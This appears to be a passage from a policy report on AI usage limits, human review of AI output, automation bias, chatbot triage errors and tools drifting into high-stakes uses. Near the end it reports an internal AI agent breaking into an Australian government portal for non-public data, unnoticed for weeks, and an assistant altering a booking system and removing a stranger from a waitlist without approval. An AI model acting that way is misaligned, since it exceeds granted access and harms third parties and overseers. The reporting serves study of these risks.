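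Some enforcement depends on intermediaries such as Databricks, whose data platform gives businesses access to OpenAI models. *Open AI mitigation requirements* says these businesses must verify or log the identity of anyone outside the business who can use their applications. Someone must also review any code the model writes before it goes into use. Logs help trace a problem afterwards, but they don't show whether the reviewer read the code.

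### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, openly challenged Anthropic's usage limits. Most customers who dislike a supplier's limits can instead ignore them quietly or buy from someone else.

Anthropic's usage policy bans weapons development and tracking people without their consent, but allows the company to agree to different terms with governments. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the court's opinion, recounts that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited two military uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

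In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply-chain risk. On 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

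Part of Anthropic's case concerned the harm from errors. Amodei argued publicly that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. When a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, its errors are irreversible and people have almost no chance to catch them. Under the expected-loss formula, its error rate would have to be extremely low, but testers cannot reproduce most of the conditions of a war. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance would remain even if the model never made a mistake, because he considered the practice incompatible with democratic values.

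*Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), an article on a conservative legal blog, reports the government's argument that the military should not have to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This argument is also about reliability, but the supplier's rather than the model's. If a commander plans an operation around Claude and Anthropic restricts its use, that failure could also get people killed.

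OpenAI writes in its principles for national security partnerships that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should determine how governments use AI. It still rules out mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without appropriate human judgement, and requires AI to be "reliable enough for the purpose". But it doesn't require a person to approve every action, so people could decide in advance what type of target a system may engage, where and for how long. This leaves more room for autonomous weapons than Anthropic's prohibition did.

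Courts have reached conflicting results on the government's two designations of Anthropic, which it made under separate laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

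On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also objected that Hegseth had not given it the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required. The court had apparently not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018 the full court had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases.

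The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse a dangerous use, but also how much a powerful customer can hurt its business for refusing. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers from Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic's refusal also covers only Claude. If another company accepts the Pentagon's terms and its model is no more reliable, the risk from autonomous weapons remains.

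### Safety measures or liability shields

Some lawyers see usage policies mainly as protection for the companies that write them. Brenda Leong, of the law firm ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI's 2025 terms were meant to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. Oliver Roberts, of Holtzman Vogel, agreed that the terms shifted liability but doubted that this would be enough in court. OpenAI's statement that it had not changed how its models behaved gives some support to the view that the terms mainly protect the company. Anthropic's contract for schools likewise makes the customer responsible for deciding when an output needs human review.

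AI companies have often acted before lawmakers. Anthropic has required professional review of medical advice to consumers since September 2023. Illinois banned AI therapy without a licensed professional in 2025, and Nevada and Utah have also restricted it. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Donelson, finds that these laws closely match the companies' policies. Anthropic began requiring review for recruitment tools in June 2024, three and a half years before the EU's high-risk rules for them are due to apply.

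Companies also borrow rules from lawmakers. OpenAI's bans on inferring emotions at work and predicting crimes from personality alone closely resemble those in the AI Act. Anthropic's 2024 policy banned emotion recognition outright, but the current one allows it for medical or safety reasons, as the Act does. Companies can also weaken their rules as quickly as they tighten them, because they don't need a legislature's approval. Within nine months, Anthropic went from banning automated credit decisions to allowing them with review.

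The two views are compatible, because a rule can protect both the supplier and the public. How much it protects the public depends on whether customers follow it, and the suppliers make little visible effort to check. They could do more, since Anthropic already verifies customers who want looser safeguards for cybersecurity or life sciences work, and OpenAI requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses. Neither company's published policies require a comparable check for a hospital that wants to use its model to recommend drug doses.

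## Does human review make a high-stakes use acceptable?

OpenAI and Anthropic let customers use their models for many high-stakes decisions if a person reviews the output, and US medical device law exempts some software whose reasoning a clinician can check. These rules depend on reviewers catching most errors, but none sets a minimum catch rate. If the reviewer in the dosing example caught 40% of the model's errors instead of 80%, three times as many would get through, and the expected loss would rise from £800 to £2,400 per dose. The expected loss without the model would still be £1,200 if colleagues still caught 80% of the doctors' own mistakes.

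### What happens when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have corrected it. Researchers first described it in aviation, and most of the recent experiments are in medicine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7) than the other group, who received correct advice. Their first choice of diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time,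 compared with 90.5% in the other group. Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average. Part of the gap, however, comes from missing the help of correct advice rather than from being misled.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separates the mistakes an AI assistant causes from those doctors would make anyway. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant followed every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not, so the doctors would have made many of the same mistakes alone. The difference of 17 points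 was not statistically significant, and one author works for the company that makes the assistant. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 exam questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the system was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors ended up with the right answer in only 31 of those, a catch rate of 34% calculated from the paper's counts. Of the 61 errors they missed, they had first answered correctly in 17 and were already wrong in 44. Lack of knowledge therefore accounted for more of the missed errors than automation bias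 did, and removing the bias would have raised the catch rate only to 52%.

Pathologists were harder to mislead in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which reports a randomised trial of AI for examining lung tissue. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists made a harmful mistake by adopting its error in 12 of those. The results were less encouraging in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), while right advice corrected a mistake in only 29.

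The largest effect comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and a hospital would probably notice a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. Still, the radiologists' accuracy fell even though they had the images and the training to read them.

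With results this varied, nobody can assume an 80% catch rate for a new use just because a qualified person will check the output.

### Invented citations in court

The people in these experiments knew researchers were assessing them. Court filings show how licensed professionals check AI output in their ordinary work, including how they check for errors that can be found in a minute.

In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents, the lawyers at first stood by the decisions and submitted copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had grown to 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing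 themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

The count shows that lawyers sometimes file work without even the simplest check. It can't show how often, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. It also leaves out invented cases that lawyers removed before filing and, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out, errors that nobody caught or that the court didn't report. Some entries are uncertain too. Lee (2026) warns that his similar British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, includes suspected and disputed incidents, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

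The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, the error rate has fallen, but lawyers may not be checking more carefully. The count may also miss a shift towards less obvious errors. Hicks notes that AI can cite a real case for a point it doesn't support, and searching for the case's name won't reveal the error.

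One lawyer left errors of this kind in place even after the other side had pointed them out. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants told the court that a brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Brinsa reports that the lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which already had a policy on AI and had given training to over 200 staff. He had to pay $2,500 under the court's order.

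Researchers also let invented references through. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them. Opposing lawyers gain from finding mistakes in a court brief, but nobody has a similar incentive to check most scientific papers or a drug dose.

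### When checking means redoing the work

Citations are easy to look up, so better habits or software could solve much of that problem. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that review has a deeper problem when a general-purpose tool produces an open-ended analysis.

Relins and Birks use policing as an example. A face recognition program gives a match score, and an officer weighs it against information the program doesn't have, such as where the suspect was that day. The officer can do this without repeating the program's work. But a language model that summarises the evidence in a case does the officer's own job. To find out whether the summary leaves out an important statement, the officer has to read all the evidence, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Relins and Birks therefore consider it incoherent to expect both the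 full time savings and the safety of human judgement. They recommend pausing the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until there is enough evidence about how it behaves there.

How far the argument applies depends on how much effort checking takes compared with doing the work. For an analysis that takes an hour, the tool saves 55 minutes if a proper check takes five minutes, and nothing if the check also takes an hour. In OpenAI's GDPval test, an expert's review cost about a quarter as much as the expert's own work, though that ratio doesn't show how many errors a review at that price would catch.

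A single document can contain errors that are easy to catch and others that are very hard to catch. In Hicks's breakdown of legal mistakes, a free search tool can detect a citation to a case that doesn't exist, but checking whether a real case supports the argument requires reading that case carefully. Noticing that the brief gives away a point the client could have won takes a lawyer who knows the client and their case, and that lawyer could probably have written the brief.

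Software can take over the checks that require the least effort. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) tested rule-based checks on 27 planted defects, including faulty references. The checks found all 27, while a language model with one general prompt found 11. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the planted defects were the kinds the checks are designed to detect. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which AI-written code passed its automated tests but was often unfit for use. An automated check can show that one kind of error is absent without showing that the work is good.

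The argument is weaker when the reviewer already knows the answer. A doctor who has just seen a patient can check an AI-written note of the visit from memory, without repeating the consultation, and the tool still saves the typing. *For the record*, a review of such tools, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a study of 200 consultations, clinicians mostly changed facts such as orders, symptoms and prescriptions, and changed the style much less often.

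Those edits show only the errors that clinicians noticed. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of these tools have mostly measured time and workload, not whether clinicians catch mistakes. According to *For the record*, omissions are especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to realise that something is missing. This is a serious weakness, since omissions accounted for most of GPT-5.1's extra errors in the poisoning records.

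Evidence on time savings gives Relins and Birks some support. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always had to edit AI-drafted replies to patients, and that measured time savings were inconsistent. Researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors concluded that editing AI drafts may take longer than writing the replies (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

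The conflict largely disappears when an organisation wants better decisions more than faster ones. The doctors in the study by Cusacovich and colleagues took 10.7% longer with the assistant but got more diagnoses right. A hospital that buys a dosing tool as a second opinion can benefit even if pharmacists spend as long on each dose as before. If it buys the tool to employ fewer pharmacists, it can't assume the remaining ones will catch the same share of errors.

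### Conditions for effective review

*From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI safety in health care, cites recent work arguing that, beyond being present, a clinician needs the knowledge to judge the output, enough free attention to consider it, the authority to decide and a real chance to step in. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

A pharmacist who has to check 300 doses in five hours has one minute for each. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military found that people are especially likely to skip checks under mental strain, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make experts follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

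Subject expertise helps, as it did for the experienced radiologists in the mammography study. In a breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%, but only 20 residents took part. General training in AI is a poor substitute, as the doctors in the 2025 trial had taken a course on evaluating AI output and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

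A reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the AI. Sources chosen by the system can make a wrong answer more convincing. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors sometimes had the right answer when the system had a wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the system's sources seemed to support the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. The groups are small, and doctors who already found an answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously. Even so, a list of references is a weaker safeguard than the patient's own test results.

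Reviewers need the authority to overrule the AI, because a nurse who spots a wrong dose can't protect the patient without the power to stop it. But that authority is far from enough, since the doctors in these experiments could reject any suggestion without justifying it to a manager and still accepted many wrong ones.

The last condition is that errors are common enough to keep the reviewer's attention. If a tool were wrong once in 8,000 uses, a pharmacist who checks 300 doses a day would see an error about once every 27 working days. At one error in 200,000 uses, the pharmacist would see one about every three years. Staying alert for that long is hard, so the catch rate may fall as the model improves. If a better model halves the error rate from 2% to 1% but the catch rate drops from 80% to 60%, the same number of errors gets through. The lung pathology trial is some evidence against this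 worry, because the AI was wrong in only 2.3% of observations and rarely misled anyone. But pathologists in a trial have more reason to stay alert than staff who have used a tool for a year.

### Designs meant to raise the catch rate

The evidence that an AI's explanations help reviewers catch its errors is poor. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

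Warning the reviewer about particular answers has worked better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a red, amber or green signal for each piece of advice. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

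The trial tested the two kinds of warning together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The researchers also wrote the errors themselves, and other models may detect those more easily than errors that models make naturally. Different models often make the same mistake, so the signal could be green when the advice is wrong. It might then mislead doctors in the same way as a source that seems to support a wrong answer.

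Several AI checkers together can still find more errors than one alone. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. All seven errors they missed were deletions of information rather than inserted mistakes, so AI checkers seem to have trouble noticing omissions, as humans do. Litvak didn't count false alarms. If reviewers had to investigate hundreds of them to find the 93 real errors, many would probably stop looking.

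Reviewers could also see the AI's answer at a different point. Someone who must commit to a judgement first might be less inclined to follow a wrong suggestion. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tried both orders. Doctors made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, so the order may matter less than expected. The radiologists' results suggest that it could still matter when the AI is often wrong.

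An organisation can measure its catch rate by planting errors, as Litvak did. A hospital could insert 100 wrong doses into the tool's output and, before any reached a patient, remove those the pharmacists missed. If the pharmacists caught 80, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 71% and 87%. The planted errors would need to include omissions, or the measured rate would be too high. Having planted errors to find might also help the pharmacists stay alert.

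Such a test should also count how often reviewers replace a right answer with a wrong one, which the expected-loss formula ignores. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI system was right in 87.5% of decisions, while doctors who had seen its answers were right in 82.6%. The doctors corrected 31 of its errors but gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right. *AI Consilium* cites other trials in which doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. These studies used written cases or exam questions, some of which may have been in the models' training data, and a doctor on a ward can notice things that no text mentions. Review can also be worthwhile when it lowers average accuracy, if the errors it catches are much more harmful than those it adds.

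## How do general-purpose tools come to be used where errors are costly?

A hospital that buys a dosing tool can appoint a reviewer and measure how many errors that person catches. General-purpose tools often reach high-stakes work without any such preparation, because nobody planned to use them there. *Use drift* is the movement of a tool, or of its outputs, into uses with a higher error cost than those it was approved for. It happens in four main ways:

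- People ask a general chatbot a question on which a lot depends.
- Staff adopt a tool for paperwork, and someone later bases a decision on what it wrote.
- A maker adds features or promotes a new use.
- An agent with a routine task takes an action that has serious consequences.

General-purpose tools easily drift into high-stakes work because a new use takes almost no money or effort. Relins and Birks point out that software for a single task needs suitable data and specialist engineers, which limited how many such systems organisations could deploy. With a general-purpose model, a new task takes only a new prompt. The model that drafts an officer's emails can also sort safeguarding referrals, which are reports that a child or vulnerable adult may be at risk. In policing, according to Relins and Birks, staff using these tools on their own initiative drive adoption as much as official projects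 do.

### Serious questions for a general chatbot

Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday can later ask the same chatbot about chest pain, where a wrong answer can do far more harm.

Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* cites OpenAI's figure that around 40 million people a day seek health advice from ChatGPT, though reports differ on which users this includes. People also take legal problems to chatbots, as the many self-represented litigants in Charlotin's database show.

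One of the most important things a chatbot can tell a patient is how soon to get help. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested the advice that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, gives on this question. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the study as the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

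The researchers wrote 60 cases and entered 16 versions of each between 9 and 11 January 2026. According to their log, the underlying model was GPT-5 mini in its thinking mode. Three doctors had first agreed on the right advice for each patient: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department immediately. For half the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring answers.

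ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 answers (52%) about two kinds of clear emergency. It underrated an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In another 128 answers, about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it recommended emergency care every time.

ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies but often missed those that were still developing. Several of its asthma answers treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, although the test results pointed to impending respiratory failure. It also made the opposite error, telling patients to see a doctor in 65% of answers to cases where they could safely stay at home. Digital Health reported that these patients were told to seek immediate care, but the 65% includes advice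 to see a doctor within weeks.

The patient's race and sex made no clear difference, but a remark designed to bias the answer did, at least in the borderline cases. In those cases, 13.3% of recommendations shifted with the remark, compared with 3.3% without it. Real patients may well include such remarks unintentionally.

### How much the test format matters

OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continually updates the model. The first objection has some merit, because the researchers told the chatbot to rely only on the information provided and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask questions first.

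In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They tried the original message, then rewrote it as a patient might and asked for either a letter choice or a free-text answer. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) covered psychiatric cases.

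| System | Message and type of answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Original message, one letter | 52% |
| Six newer models | Original message, one letter | 17% |
| Six newer models | Patient-style message, one letter | 21% |
| Six newer models | Patient-style message, free answer | 50% |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatric cases | Patient-style message, one of four levels | 5.5% |

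The 52% and 17% are not directly comparable because Ramaswamy and colleagues used 16 versions of each case, while Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only the basic one. On those basic versions, ChatGPT Health underrated one emergency out of four, or 25%. Across all 60 cases, it did about as well as the newer models: 80.0% of its answers were in the acceptable range, compared with 81.8% of theirs.

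The 50% for free answers is less alarming than it looks, because all of those answers recommended same-day care. The four-level scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so the scorers counted them as the slower option. Most of the free answers also told patients to seek more urgent care depending on something they should check or report, but a single-message test leaves no chance to follow up. A clinician who reviewed a sample judged 20 of 23 answers safe.

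The format can also have the opposite effect. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models on an asthma case they wrote themselves. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a lettered option, but in all 25 when it could write freely. Claude models gave the right answer every time in both formats.

The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails people in an emergency. But a patient whose breathing is getting worse may not be able to wait until the afternoon, and advice that depends on a further check works only if the patient does it properly.

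Weilnhammer and colleagues ran a larger test on psychiatric cases, using 112 that ranged from routine worries to emergencies. They ran most of the tests in March 2026. The 15 chatbots underrated 23 of 415 emergencies, recommending care within 24 to 48 hours in all 23. They often recognised that a patient was deteriorating badly, but treated the lack of a familiar warning sign, such as current violence, as a reason for less urgency. The 95% confidence interval for this error rate is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the chatbots all answered the same small set of cases.

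The other 763 errors were all too cautious, so missed emergencies would account for most of the harm in this test only if each was at least 34 times as bad as a false alarm. That is plausible when a miss could be fatal. But emergencies made up a quarter of the test cases and are presumably much rarer among real users, so false alarms would account for a larger share of the harm in real use. On average, two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level of urgency only 63% of the time.

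The chatbots reported high confidence in 96% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies, so their stated confidence didn't help identify the errors. Newer versions weren't reliably better. In four comparisons within the same model family, the newer model recognised more emergencies in two, the same share in one and fewer in one. The most recent models in the test date from early 2026, so the results may not hold for current ones.

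All these tests leave out a large part of the problem, because the researchers put the relevant facts into a single message. In the psychiatric test, the typical message was 564 words long. A real patient may write 20 words and leave out the most important symptom. Some patients won't see their question as medical. Weilnhammer and colleagues give the example of someone with mania who wants to discuss a grand plan. A developer that applied extra safeguards only to health questions might miss that conversation.

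Even a low miss rate affects many people when a chatbot has millions of users. If 40 million people ask it for health advice each day and 1 in 10,000 of them has an emergency, there will be 4,000 emergencies a day. If the chatbot underestimates the urgency of 5% of these, it will advise 200 people a day to seek care later than they should, though some of them will go to hospital anyway.

### Paperwork that later informs a decision

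Relins and Birks use a hypothetical police force to illustrate a less visible way that a tool can drift into uses where errors are costly. An officer uses a language model to summarise an incident report, which looks like a harmless way to save time. Later, a supervisor reads the summary when deciding whether to escalate a safeguarding concern. If the summary leaves out that a child was in the house, the supervisor may decide not to act.

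Nobody in this example uses the tool carelessly. The officer was at the incident and could have spotted the omission, but had little reason to check a routine summary closely. The supervisor, who wasn't there, has good reason to check it. Review works best when one person knows both the facts and what depends on them, but here that knowledge is split between the officer and the supervisor.

A pilot project would probably not reveal the problem. Suppose the force produces 50,000 summaries a year, 1% of them omit an important fact, and supervisors use 2% of all summaries for safeguarding decisions. If the omissions are spread evenly, about 10 safeguarding decisions a year will rely on a summary with an important omission. A trial of 1,000 summaries would probably include no such case. Evaluators might find a few omissions in reports of minor thefts and conclude, correctly, that those did no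 harm.

The same thing can happen when a tool sorts reports instead of summarising them. Relins and Birks describe a system that consistently ranks incoming reports of one type of crime too low. Each ranking looks like routine administration, but together they could give one group of victims a worse service.

Documented equivalents are hard to find, but two entries on the AI Incident Database's *government of australia* page are fairly close. In one, a Deloitte report for the Australian government allegedly contained AI-generated citations and an invented legal quotation. In the other, reviewers reportedly fed grant applications into generative AI to produce their assessments. The grant case is closer to the police example because funding decisions depend on such assessments, but the alleged fault was a breach of confidentiality. Neither entry shows that a wrong output changed a decision.

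Such cases may be rare, but they would be hard to trace. A file normally records what the supervisor decided and why, but may not show that a model wrote the summary. If the decision turns out badly, investigators may blame the supervisor's judgement without comparing the summary with the original report.

### New features and new markets

Makers also deliberately move their tools into higher-stakes uses. People were already asking ChatGPT about their health when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Digital Health reports that the service lets users in the United States connect their medical records. Turning an existing use into a separate product may affect who is legally responsible for the product's mistakes.

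Access to a patient's records should make a chatbot's answers more useful, because the chatbot can account for details such as kidney function. Access also makes the answers more personal, and the FDA's discussion paper treats more personal outputs as more directive. A patient may reasonably give more weight to advice based on their own test results than to general information about a disease.

The study by Ramaswamy and colleagues gives some idea of how this extra information affects the answers, because they wrote each case with and without details such as laboratory results and vital signs. With the details, ChatGPT Health gave many fewer false alarms. It correctly told people they could stay at home in 66% of answers, compared with 5% when it had just the symptoms and history.

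ChatGPT Health recognised ketoacidosis in all 16 answers based on symptoms and history, but underrated it in 5 of 16 when it also had the test results. In some of those 5, it described normal potassium and creatinine levels as reassuring, although the other results met the criteria for an emergency. The sample is small and covers only one illness, but it shows how more information can make an answer worse if the model gives weight to the wrong details.

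The details also affected a ChatGPT Health safety feature, a notice directing people to crisis support. In one case about a patient with suicidal thoughts, the notice appeared in all 16 conversations without test results and in none of the 16 with them. In another case, it appeared in 7 of 16 without them and in all 16 with them. Ordinary laboratory results have little to do with whether someone needs crisis support, so either pattern would have been difficult to predict.

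A chatbot's maker can't assume that earlier safety tests still apply once it connects the chatbot to medical records. OpenAI's updates since January may have fixed some of these problems.

### Agents that overstep a routine task

A patient who asks about chest pain has at least chosen to ask a medical question, but an agent given a harmless task can take a harmful step that nobody asked for.

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for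 Australia* (2026) and said the unauthorised access happened during internal training and evaluation.

The direct harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, or deleted anything. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the information as "not particularly sensitive". The government closed the portal, which researchers had relied on, and moved the data to more secure systems. It also had to investigate the breach and set up a taskforce.

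But nobody stopped the agent, and it took a long time for anyone to notice what it had done. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next day, 12 weeks after the breach. If the agent had taken something more valuable, they would have had no chance to limit the damage.

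The Australian prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that the incident mattered more for what it revealed about the country's preparedness than for its immediate effects. The review predicts more incidents and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed comparable ones outside Australia.

The case shows that an agent's task is a poor guide to the harm it could do. Anyone who graded this agent by its assignment, collecting figures on health spending, would have considered it low-risk. The case is weak evidence of how often agents on sale to the public do such things, since this one was under test and had fewer safeguards.

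The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, described a smaller incident in which an AI assistant was supposed to book gym classes for its user. Without approval, the assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The harm was minor, but it fell on a stranger who had never agreed to deal with an AI agent. The same behaviour on a hospital waiting list could delay someone's operation.

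ASD advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks, limit their access and approve their actions. The first measure would not have prevented this incident, because booking a gym class is already low-risk. Limiting what the agent could change, or requiring approval before it altered another customer's booking, would have been more useful.

### People with no professional to ask

Use drift isn't always harmful. Someone who can't afford a lawyer or get a doctor's appointment may be better off with an imperfect answer than with none. As with the ward's dosing tool, a general-purpose tool should be compared with what would happen without it.

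Suppose 100 people with a medical emergency follow a chatbot's advice, and it correctly sends 94 of them to hospital, an error rate of 6%. At that same error rate, the chatbot gets 24 more people the care they need if only 70 would have gone without it, but keeps four people away if 98 would have gone anyway.

The same wrong answer can also help one person and harm another. If a chatbot tells a patient with ketoacidosis to see a doctor within two days, the patient is better off if they had planned to wait a week, but may be worse off if they were about to leave for the hospital. The triage tests count the answer as the same error in both cases, and none of them included a comparison group of people deciding without a chatbot. The tests can therefore show that chatbots make dangerous mistakes, but not whether chatbots make people less safe overall.

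Some of the results are encouraging for people who would otherwise have to guess. ChatGPT Health recognised every stroke and case of meningitis in its test, and the psychiatric chatbots caught about 94% of emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues also mentioned a barrier to getting care in half of their messages, which made no clear difference to how often ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency.

Advice to see a doctor does little for someone who can't get to one, and false alarms can be expensive for people who pay for their own care. If a chatbot sends an uninsured patient to a clinic for an ordinary sore throat, the visit may cost them a week's wages, when a well-insured patient would lose only an afternoon.

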